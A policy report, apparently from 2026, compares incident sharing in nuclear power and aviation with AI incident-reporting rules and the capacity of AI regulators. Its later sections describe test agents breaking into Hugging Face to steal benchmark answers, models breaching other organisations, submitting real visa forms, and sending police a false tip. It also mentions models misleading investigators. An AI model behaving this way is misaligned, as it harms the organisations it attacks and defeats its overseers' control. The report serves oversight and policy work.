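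The company didn't do enough. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after discovering that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". In January 1988, he sent another letter about the plant's "serious performance problems". Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded the letter to the NRC with a note claiming that it raised no new substantive issues. Within a few months, both he and the chairman announced they were leaving.

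The plant stayed shut for about two years. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost to the company at about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest the NRC had imposed.

INPO had known for more than a year that the plant was badly run, but a private letter wasn't enough to change it. Pate's later criticism was more effective because the plant was already closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. Rees argued that INPO depends on the NRC in this way. A chief executive who ignores INPO's inspectors knows that federal inspectors may follow, and other operators want to fix a weak plant before the government steps in. INPO probably saw how serious the plant's problems were before the NRC did, but only the NRC could close it.

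### Why operators care about each other's accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gives U.S. nuclear operators a financial stake in one another's safety. Each must buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, whoever was at fault. The country has about 95 reactors, so these contributions could add up to about $15 billion. A company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion, in yearly instalments, for a competitor's accident.

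No company has ever had to pay under this arrangement. Claims from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the first layer of insurance. A well-run plant would have to contribute as much as a badly run one. The act also limits the industry's total liability, so the public could bear part of the cost of a very large accident. Critics call this limit a subsidy that weakens the incentive to be careful.

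Rees thought the political danger mattered more. Another meltdown anywhere in the country might turn the public against every plant, and in that sense each operator was a hostage of the others. Later events support him. After Fukushima, Japan closed all its reactors, even the ones at Onagawa that had shut down safely, and Germany permanently closed eight of its own.

American utilities also had little to lose by sharing. In 1979, most of them had a regional monopoly and were rivals only in a loose sense, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania. INPO survived when several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, but by then utilities had been sharing for nearly 20 years.

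US plants improved greatly after INPO began its work. In 1980, they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and since the early 2000s they have usually produced around 90%. Plants that seldom break down are often safer, but not always. INPO wasn't the only cause of the improvement. The NRC also became stricter after 1979, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that competition and mergers raised output by about 10% at the plants they affected. INPO's teams visited Davis-Besse while acid was eating through its reactor's lid without finding the hole, which the company discovered during its own repair work.

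### WANO

In 1983, Soviet engineers running tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods, which should shut down a reactor, could briefly increase its power. Chernobyl had the same type of reactor, but its operators didn't know this when they pressed the emergency shutdown button during the 1986 disaster.

In 1989, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to share this kind of knowledge. WANO sends teams to inspect members' plants and distributes reports about failures, much as INPO does in the United States. Almost every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it.

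WANO has less influence over its members than INPO has over its own. No single regulator backs it, its members don't all use the same insurer, and they operate in dozens of countries with different laws. TEPCO was a member before the Fukushima accident, but WANO's inspections concentrated on how people ran their plants, not on whether the sea wall was high enough. After the accident, WANO added design and emergency planning to its reviews and made them more frequent, but members still have to act on the advice themselves.

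### Thousands of near misses near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying above the 200-foot limit on its route along the Potomac River, but even at that limit it might have passed only 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The controller had relied on the helicopter's crew to see the jet and avoid it.

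The United States had more channels for reporting near misses than any other country, and those channels had produced plenty of evidence of this danger. The NTSB's chairwoman presented the agency's analysis in her Senate testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). The table combines her figures from that testimony with one she gave in March 2025, reported by Texas Public Radio in *'There's a serious safety issue,' investigators say following DCA midair collision* (2025).

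| Evidence of close encounters near the airport | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by airline pilots of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Automatic commands in cockpits to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Aeroplane and helicopter within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
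| Aeroplane within 500 feet of a helicopter on either of two river routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |

The 15,214 encounters amount to about one for every 62 commercial flights into or out of the airport. Many were probably harmless, since two aircraft a mile apart may be flying away from each other. But in 85 of them, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

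Nobody put this evidence together before the collision. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS, didn't ask the FAA for data and didn't routinely monitor how high its helicopters flew. Its own safety system had no record of any near miss near the airport. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by the NTSB's data specialist, reports that 49% of helicopters on the route had exceeded its altitude limits at least once. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, could see its own pilots' reports and cockpit alerts but not the FAA's radar data on how close aircraft came. It often reviewed alerts months after they occurred.

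Helicopter operators mostly didn't know they had set off alarms in other aircraft. One changed its procedures as soon as it found out, so at least some would have used the information if the FAA had passed it on.

The FAA had the most information, because its air traffic staff could access almost every source. One of the agency's systems searches radar data for risky encounters and sends them to a reviewer. It produced 874 reports for the Washington area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. This is the first level of technical competence, reading the evidence. Someone at the second level would have asked why a system designed to find dangerous encounters had produced 874 reports in one area if none of the encounters was dangerous.

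Some FAA employees did notice. Controllers at the airport formed a working group after a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013. They proposed moving or closing the stretch of the helicopter route beside the airport, but their managers rejected the idea and the controllers never heard why. They then asked the FAA to mark dangerous places on helicopter pilots' charts as "hotspots". The agency refused because it used that word only for places on the ground. The Associated Press's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) adds that in 2023 the FAA turned down a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport.

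"The data was in their own systems," Homendy said of the FAA, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). The agency was also supposed to review its helicopter routes every year but couldn't show that it had reviewed Washington's.

Fifty years after TWA 514, the NTSB found that FAA air traffic staff were still afraid of retaliation if they raised safety concerns. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* quotes Homendy telling senators that many people had been afraid to talk to her investigators. She had asked everyone at the NTSB's hearing to promise not to retaliate against witnesses, but said it happened anyway.

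The FAA also demanded less hazard sharing of itself than of the companies it regulates. Its rules require an airline that finds a hazard to tell anyone who could reduce it but, as Price points out, its guidance for its own air traffic organisation doesn't call for sharing hazards with outsiders.

In its 50 recommendations, the NTSB asks the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of these encounters and promptly tell the people involved. Without a shared definition, two offices can't compare risks or tell whether a risk is growing. A public database would let outsiders notice dangerous patterns without revealing which pilots made the reports. In February 2026, Homendy told senators that the FAA had begun to evaluate its data but still hadn't produced a simple definition.

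The FAA has made the airspace near the airport safer. It restricted helicopters and cut the limit on arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised it to 30 in January 2026, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026). In May, the FAA said controllers near congested airports no longer relied on pilots to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart by sight.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, published a review for Congress on 18 November 2026. It found that the FAA hadn't consistently used its information to spot new dangers or check whether its remedies worked. The committee's chairman, James Bagian, said the weaknesses existed "both prior to and since the accident", according to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*. The weaknesses since the accident are more worrying than the earlier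 ones, because by then everyone knew where to look for problems.

### What made sharing work

Airlines and nuclear operators gain from hearing about each other's failures partly because they use similar machines and charts. A valve that sticks at one Babcock & Wilcox reactor may stick at another, and a confusing chart for Dulles can mislead any pilot who lands there. An accident at one company can also hurt its rivals, because frightened passengers may avoid flying altogether and an angry public may want to close every reactor. A company has less to gain from keeping a failure secret if a competitor's accident would hurt it almost as much as one of its own.

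People still need protection before they will admit mistakes. NASA and MITRE remove names, and INPO keeps its scores within the industry. None of the three can fine anybody, but each depends on a regulator that can. The FAA encourages pilots to report to NASA by promising not to suspend their licences, a promise it could make only because it had the power to suspend them. INPO's members listen to it more carefully because the NRC can shut their plants. Compulsory reports and public investigations also guarantee that the worst failures come out even if companies become less willing to share. New laws require AI developers to report some serious incidents too.

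Someone then has to understand the reports. At Three Mile Island, the people who sorted them weren't nuclear engineers, and the FAA's reviewers were checking for broken rules. INPO uses people who have run reactors, and later checks whether plants have followed its advice. A regulator that receives thousands of reports has to pick out the few that describe problems that could cause the next accident. This is harder than collecting reports, and the regulator needs enough technical competence to do it.

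Even that isn't enough if nobody has to act. The controllers in Washington understood the danger and had told their managers. But the FAA was responsible for the route, for the air traffic and for overseeing its own safety. Congress or the Department of Transportation could have ordered it to move the route, but managers inside the agency turned down the controllers' proposals. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and it usually does so after people have died. On 11 March 2025, it published an urgent recommendation to restrict the route. Three days later, the FAA removed from its charts the stretch that its controllers had wanted to move for more than a decade.

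## What must AI developers report after an incident, and do their competitors learn from it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Nobody was hurt, but it was one of the first publicly known cases of AI models attacking another company on their own. Laws about reporting AI incidents had very little effect on what happened next.

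### Who disclosed the breach

KQED reports that the intrusion involved more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. Hugging Face detected it, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. By then the two companies were investigating together, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). In late August, OpenAI published a fuller report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own findings.

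OpenAI was much more open than Babcock & Wilcox, which hadn't told its customers about the sticking valves on its reactors. But OpenAI had less to gain from silence, because its victim had already gone public.

California's AI law did not require a report on the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a think tank that studies AI governance. The brief says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited.

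Other developers learned from the breach mostly because it was in the news. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that these developers soon found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Anthropic disclosed before the end of July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party.

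Some of the causes could easily recur at a rival. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with the partner that helped run its evaluations. Any developer that hires outside evaluators could have the same misunderstanding.

Knowing about the danger wasn't enough to prevent more incidents, though. In another Anthropic test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed one incomplete application in May and 19 more in August, after Anthropic had disclosed its earlier breaches. The department processed none of them.

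### What the rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists four categories. Two cover deaths or injuries that result from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or from the developer losing control of the model. The third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

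Counting deaths requires only the first level of competence, reading the evidence. Deciding whether a harmless event revealed a much greater danger takes at least the second level, because someone has to question the developer's account of what the model could have done next. The California threshold therefore suits an office with few AI specialists, but it excludes most of the events the office could learn from.

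New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, with a shorter reporting deadline. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply.

The US federal government has only voluntary guidance. On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten practices for developers that train or test advanced agents. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so the document appears as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions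 that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | Much the same as in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | Significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits |
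| **Near misses** | No, apart from some deception | No, apart from some deception | Only as supporting data | Yes |
| **Internal testing** | Not clearly | Not clearly | Unclear before a model is on the market | Yes |
| **Deadline** | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No fixed number of days |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state office | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Affected parties, CAISSI and the NSA |
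| **Independent investigation** | Not required | Not required | Not required | Outside audit advised |
| **Are rivals told?** | Only through an anonymised annual summary | Only through annual reports | Not routinely | Encouraged |

Of the four sets of rules, only the federal practices clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, the visa forms and near misses alike, and developers are free to ignore them. The EU code comes closer to covering all of these than the state laws do. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, so OpenAI had good reason to notify the EU. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help, but it doesn't have to investigate each incident.

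California exempts the reports from public-records law, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains, and publishes only a yearly summary without names. A competitor might wait a year for a warning that leaves out most of the useful detail. The public can also submit reports through the state's portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so a victim like Hugging Face could report a breach even if the developer didn't.

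California also has no routine way to discover what developers leave out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a fair criticism of any law that relies on companies to report themselves, but it is more serious in a state without resident inspectors.

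California may tighten the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that the state must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks the governor was wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill in 2024 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

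OpenAI, which opposed the 2024 bill, now wants SB 53 extended. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover what happened to Hugging Face, but probably not the visa applications, because the model used a public form.

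### The White House reporting process

After Anthropic reported the visa applications in October, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* cites an Axios report that the task force called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. The report mentions no penalty for ignoring the demand and no way to check compliance.

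At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The federal practices, which came out the next day, are a separate effort with a narrower subject. In early November, Hoefer (2026) wrote in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that parts of the government were still building the systems for incident reporting. Developers therefore had an instruction to report at once, but no settled procedure for doing so and no clear legal consequence if they didn't.

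Congress could supply both. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, includes incident reporting and independent audits. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Experience with ordinary cyberattacks suggests that this could take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the rule needed to put the law into effect was still under White House review on 11 November 2026.

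### How long developers take to notice

On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later and told the police in early October, so nearly all the delay was in detection. The police criticised the company for taking roughly two months to detect and report it.

OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia that its agents had breached the Medicare portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. That total includes the time OpenAI took to detect the breach as well as the time it took to report it, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 72 days. OpenAI needs better monitoring if it discovered the breach late, but a legal deadline would help more if it knew early and waited. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

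A reporting deadline usually starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that took 72 days to notice an incident could report it on day 87 and still meet California's 15-day limit, if the law covered that incident. Aviation deadlines work similarly, but pilots usually know when they have nearly hit another aircraft. A developer running thousands of agents may have to search its logs to discover an incident.

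Meanwhile, the evidence may disappear, because organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar's contributor. An Australian investigator who started on the day OpenAI gave notice would have had six days before the first records expired. Under the federal practices, developers are therefore asked to monitor agents at several levels and to place decoys that raise an alarm if an agent goes where it shouldn't. A regulator could check this monitoring before anything goes wrong, but only if its staff understand how an agent might avoid it.

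### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief recommends seven changes to the reporting rules in US states and the EU. Most have a counterpart in aviation or nuclear power.

| GovAI's recommendation | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | EU aviation rules |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | US nuclear plants report events at any power level |
| Require independent investigation of the most serious cases | NTSB investigations of air accidents |
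| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Aircraft registration numbers |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Flight recorders |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Immunity for pilots who report to NASA |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | INPO's follow-up inspections |

Both industries support reporting near misses, but the FAA had no objective definition of one before the 2025 collision near Washington, which is a warning that reporting rules need one. The federal practices define an AI near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. This is harder to measure than the distance between two aircraft. If an agent tries to open a forbidden website and a filter blocks it, one company might report a near miss while another might consider it proof that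 the filter works.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 study, counts near misses as incidents. Its abstract describes case studies of nine safety-critical industries and compares reporting that is compulsory above a threshold with voluntary reporting. American aviation requires reports of accidents but leaves reports of near misses mostly voluntary. A similar division would probably suit AI, since a regulator with a small staff couldn't read a report on every blocked request.

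Nuclear power offers a strong precedent for requiring AI developers to report incidents in internal tests. A stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 did no damage while the reactor was running at low power, but the same fault later contributed to the Three Mile Island accident. Testing an AI model can likewise reveal a fault that would do more harm after release. The model may even be more dangerous during testing than after release, because developers often test models with some safeguards removed.

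Independent investigation would be a larger change. OpenAI could decide how much outside investigators saw of the Hugging Face breach, whereas an airline can't choose whether the NTSB investigates its crash. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours and giving the agency the power to obtain the information it needs to find the cause. An agency investigating AI incidents could accept help from a developer's engineers, as the NTSB does from manufacturers, but it would also need its own staff who can interpret an AI agent's logs.

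After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in 2024, nobody saved the cockpit voice recording before the recorder overwrote it after two hours. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours. AI regulators could avoid a similar loss by requiring developers to keep data for longer than the 72 or 84 days that recent incidents took to surface. The federal practices recommend preserving model weights, logs and records of blocked actions as far as an investigation needs them.

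Tracing an AI agent to its owner has no real equivalent in nuclear regulation, because a reactor's owner is already known. But an organisation under attack from an unknown agent needs to know whom to call. Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission.

Aviation offers two models for a safe harbour. One gives individual pilots immunity when they report to NASA. Under the other, the FAA generally doesn't fine an airline that promptly discloses a violation and fixes the cause. The second is closer to what AI developers would need. Both depend on the FAA's power to punish pilots and airlines that stay silent, so California couldn't use either model to reward OpenAI for reporting an incident it had no duty to report.

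The last recommendation has the best support from experience. People warned of the danger before both Three Mile Island and the Washington collision, but nobody made sure that anyone acted on the warnings. Under the federal practices, developers should replay an incident to see whether their new controls would have caught it. This check is sensible, but no outside body has to confirm that the developer did it.

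### Why developers hesitate to share

A detailed incident report can reveal how a developer trains its models, how it tests them and what it plans to release. California therefore keeps these reports out of public records, and its law requires officials to limit access to reports on internal use of models to people with a specific need to know, according to the text published by the California Legislature. This confidentiality addresses the objection to giving a government such details, but developers may still object to sharing them with competitors.

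Removing names could help with that. In 2024, MITRE, the organisation that handles US airlines' pooled safety data, launched a similar scheme for AI incidents. Anyone can submit a report, and a group of trusted contributors receives anonymised data. More than 15 companies worked on the project, including Microsoft, Intel and JPMorgan Chase, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on MITRE's list. Anonymity would also protect frontier developers less than it protects airlines, because there are dozens of airlines, while engineers at one frontier developer could often guess which of three or four rivals had an agent do something unusual.

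Antitrust law forbids competitors from using safety meetings as cover for fixing prices or agreeing to hold back products, so developers might worry that a frank talk about a dangerous model would look like collusion over its release date. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar worry about cyberattacks in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. The same reasoning should cover a description of what an AI agent did and which control failed. An agreement by several companies to delay their models would be much riskier legally. Companies can also report to a government agency or a body like INPO, which passes on the lesson without rivals having to negotiate with one another.

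Liability is the hardest obstacle. Hoefer notes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Timothy Laseter, a business school professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, fears that companies will hide vulnerabilities if reporting them automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown. The federal practices don't address legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. The National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate to preserve privilege. This is sound legal advice, but lawyers could then write the reports to reveal as little as possible.

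IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours that protect developers from liability arising from their reports. The 2022 law on cyberattacks already provides a version of this by barring courts from accepting a company's report to CISA as evidence against it. SC Media's *One report, many missions*, which discusses that law, argues that such protections should stay with a report when one agency passes it to another. Otherwise a report made to CISA could reach an agency that doesn't offer the same protections.

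A safe harbour that also covered the harm itself would leave victims without compensation and give developers less reason to be careful. Aviation avoids this by excluding accidents from pilots' immunity. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would be protected for reporting that an agent had nearly escaped its limits, but Hugging Face could still sue over a break-in. The developer's report couldn't be used in court, but the victim could still prove its case with server logs and other evidence.

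An incident report could also help attackers, since it may describe an unrepaired software flaw or a way to avoid a developer's monitoring. Security researchers already handle this by telling the affected company first and publishing after it has had time to fix the flaw. The federal practices follow a similar order, with affected parties receiving timelines and transcripts while the public gets details where appropriate. Rival developers need enough detail to look for the same fault, but they seldom need working instructions for exploiting it. Officials could use security to justify permanent secrecy, particularly since the NSA is one of the recipients.

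### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes large developers such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to exchange some safety information with each other. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), members can tell each other about weaknesses that would let somebody defeat a model's protections, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement covers only dangers to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

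A breach like the one at Hugging Face could fall under the last heading, because it demonstrated an advanced ability to attack computers. A model that sent a false police tip is harder to place, because it needed no dangerous skill and no outsider was trying to misuse it. The agreement's categories mostly describe what people might do with a model, but many of the 2026 incidents involved agents doing something nobody had asked for.

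The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how members implement and use the agreement, so it is hard to tell whether any member heard about another's escaped agents before newspapers reported on them. Developers discovered similar incidents after July, which suggests that any earlier warnings hadn't led to a thorough search.

INPO's members also share information in private, but its inspectors and the NRC press them to act on what they learn. AI developers also compete more directly than the utilities that founded INPO, because a customer who loses confidence in one AI model can switch to a competitor's the same day. A developer might still want to help its rivals avoid a disaster that would bring strict regulation for all of them. Rees thought this motive had mattered most to nuclear operators.

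### Who the rules leave out

The reporting rules focus on the companies that build the models, although the organisations harmed often don't develop AI. TechRadar's contributor argues that the federal practices leave out these victims, because the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and none of the known victims was doing either when an agent reached it. He sells services to companies in that position, so he has an interest in the argument, but the gap is real. If a criminal tricks an agent into attacking a hospital, the federal definition doesn't count this as a control incident because somebody instructed the agent, even though the hospital's systems would be damaged just as badly.

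The practices ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, but there is no deadline for doing so and no penalty for failing to. Under California's law, reports go to the state, not to the victim. Organisations may therefore have to protect themselves by keeping logs for longer and requiring prompt notice in their contracts with software suppliers.

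Smaller and openly available models are a separate problem. SB 53 and the RAISE Act identify frontier models largely by the computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. The experiment undermines the assumption that only the largest models can do serious harm. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer usually can't see what they do with it and so can't report an incident.

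Matias and Zhang want the rules to depend on how independently an agent acts, where it is used and which tools it has, and they want reports collected from everyone who supplies or runs it. That would catch many more of the dangerous cases, but it would also cover thousands of businesses, and New York's new office could receive far more reports than its staff could understand. Starting with the largest developers is easier to defend if the state also accepts voluntary reports from everyone else, as MITRE's scheme does.

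The agent's own account of an incident may also be unreliable. Matias and Zhang warn that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. The federal practices recommend that people verify the key facts and that developers cross-check them with models from a different family. Investigators should also compare the agent's account with records from the systems it entered, because the agent is less likely to have been able to alter those.

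## How much technical capacity do AI regulators have now?

To check an AI agent's account of an incident, a regulator needs staff who can interpret the logs and a legal right to obtain them. In late 2026, hardly any government body has both. The British and American testing centres have skilled people but need a developer's consent to examine a model. The EU AI Office can demand access, but its safety unit has only about 40 people. California and New York have laws that require reports, but their officials can't test models.

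### UK AISI

UK AISI is the best-funded body of its kind. The British government gave it £240 million in 2025, presumably to spend over several years, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In August 2025 it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, which is nearly two years of AISI's current budget.

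Developers let UK AISI test their most powerful models before release. In November 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart published results from joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes examined what the model could do in biology, hacking and software development, and whether its safeguards worked. Publicly known tricks got past the safeguards in most cases. Anthropic could have discovered this itself but would have had less reason to publish it.

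UK AISI's tests have since become much harder, and for GPT-6 Astra they included long simulated cyberattacks. To run one, staff have to build a realistic computer network, give the model tools and follow what it does over many steps. This takes at least the third level of competence (repeating the test), and designing a new simulation is closer to original research. But when many of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing, the institute could ask OpenAI for better records but could not require them.

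It also can't delay a release or fine anyone. Even the DNFSB, the advisory board for US nuclear weapons sites, has more legal power.

UK AISI buys some of its evaluations. According to a Contracts Finder notice (2025), it awarded a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for outside evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025 because it wanted to "massively increase" the number it had.

Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the October 2026 budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The unit could become Britain's equivalent of an air accident investigator for AI. But if it has to ask developers for their logs, it will have the same problem as UK AISI.

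### CAISSI

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Testing alone could use up much of that money. At list prices, ARC Prize's puzzle tests of GPT-6 Astra would have cost 3.6% of CAISI's annual funding.

The centre has also lost staff and had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been acting director since then.

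CAISSI still issues guidance, such as the practices for AI incidents it issued in October. But by August, when Congress began asking why, it had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Outside experts can't look for mistakes in an evaluation they haven't seen, and a developer is under less pressure to fix a problem that only officials know about. By contrast, the nuclear reactor developer NuScale had to answer the NRC's advisory committee in public.

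The White House has taken more control. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported in October a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally.

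The administration said it made the change because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters also think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrass technology companies. Both could be right, since a better-funded CAISSI could run more tests and still be unable to publish the results.

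Like the UK's AISI, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its role is less clear now that the administration encourages developers to police themselves and hire their own evaluators. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force might eventually clarify that role. But Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained in October that nobody knew whether the force's leader would have authority to review the most advanced models (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

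### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The office employs more than 140 people, but only some of them enforce the rules for advanced models. Its safety unit has just over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary answer reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan puts the number at 36. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and a second unit, which handles regulation and compliance, together had 71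 people in July 2026, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027.

The office first used its new powers in late August. It asked some developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies why they hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers of models that might pose large-scale risks got extra questions, Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

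According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about monitoring is well chosen, because a developer that can't follow what its model is doing may not know how many incidents it has had. A few well-informed officials could write such questions, but checking the answers will take more people.

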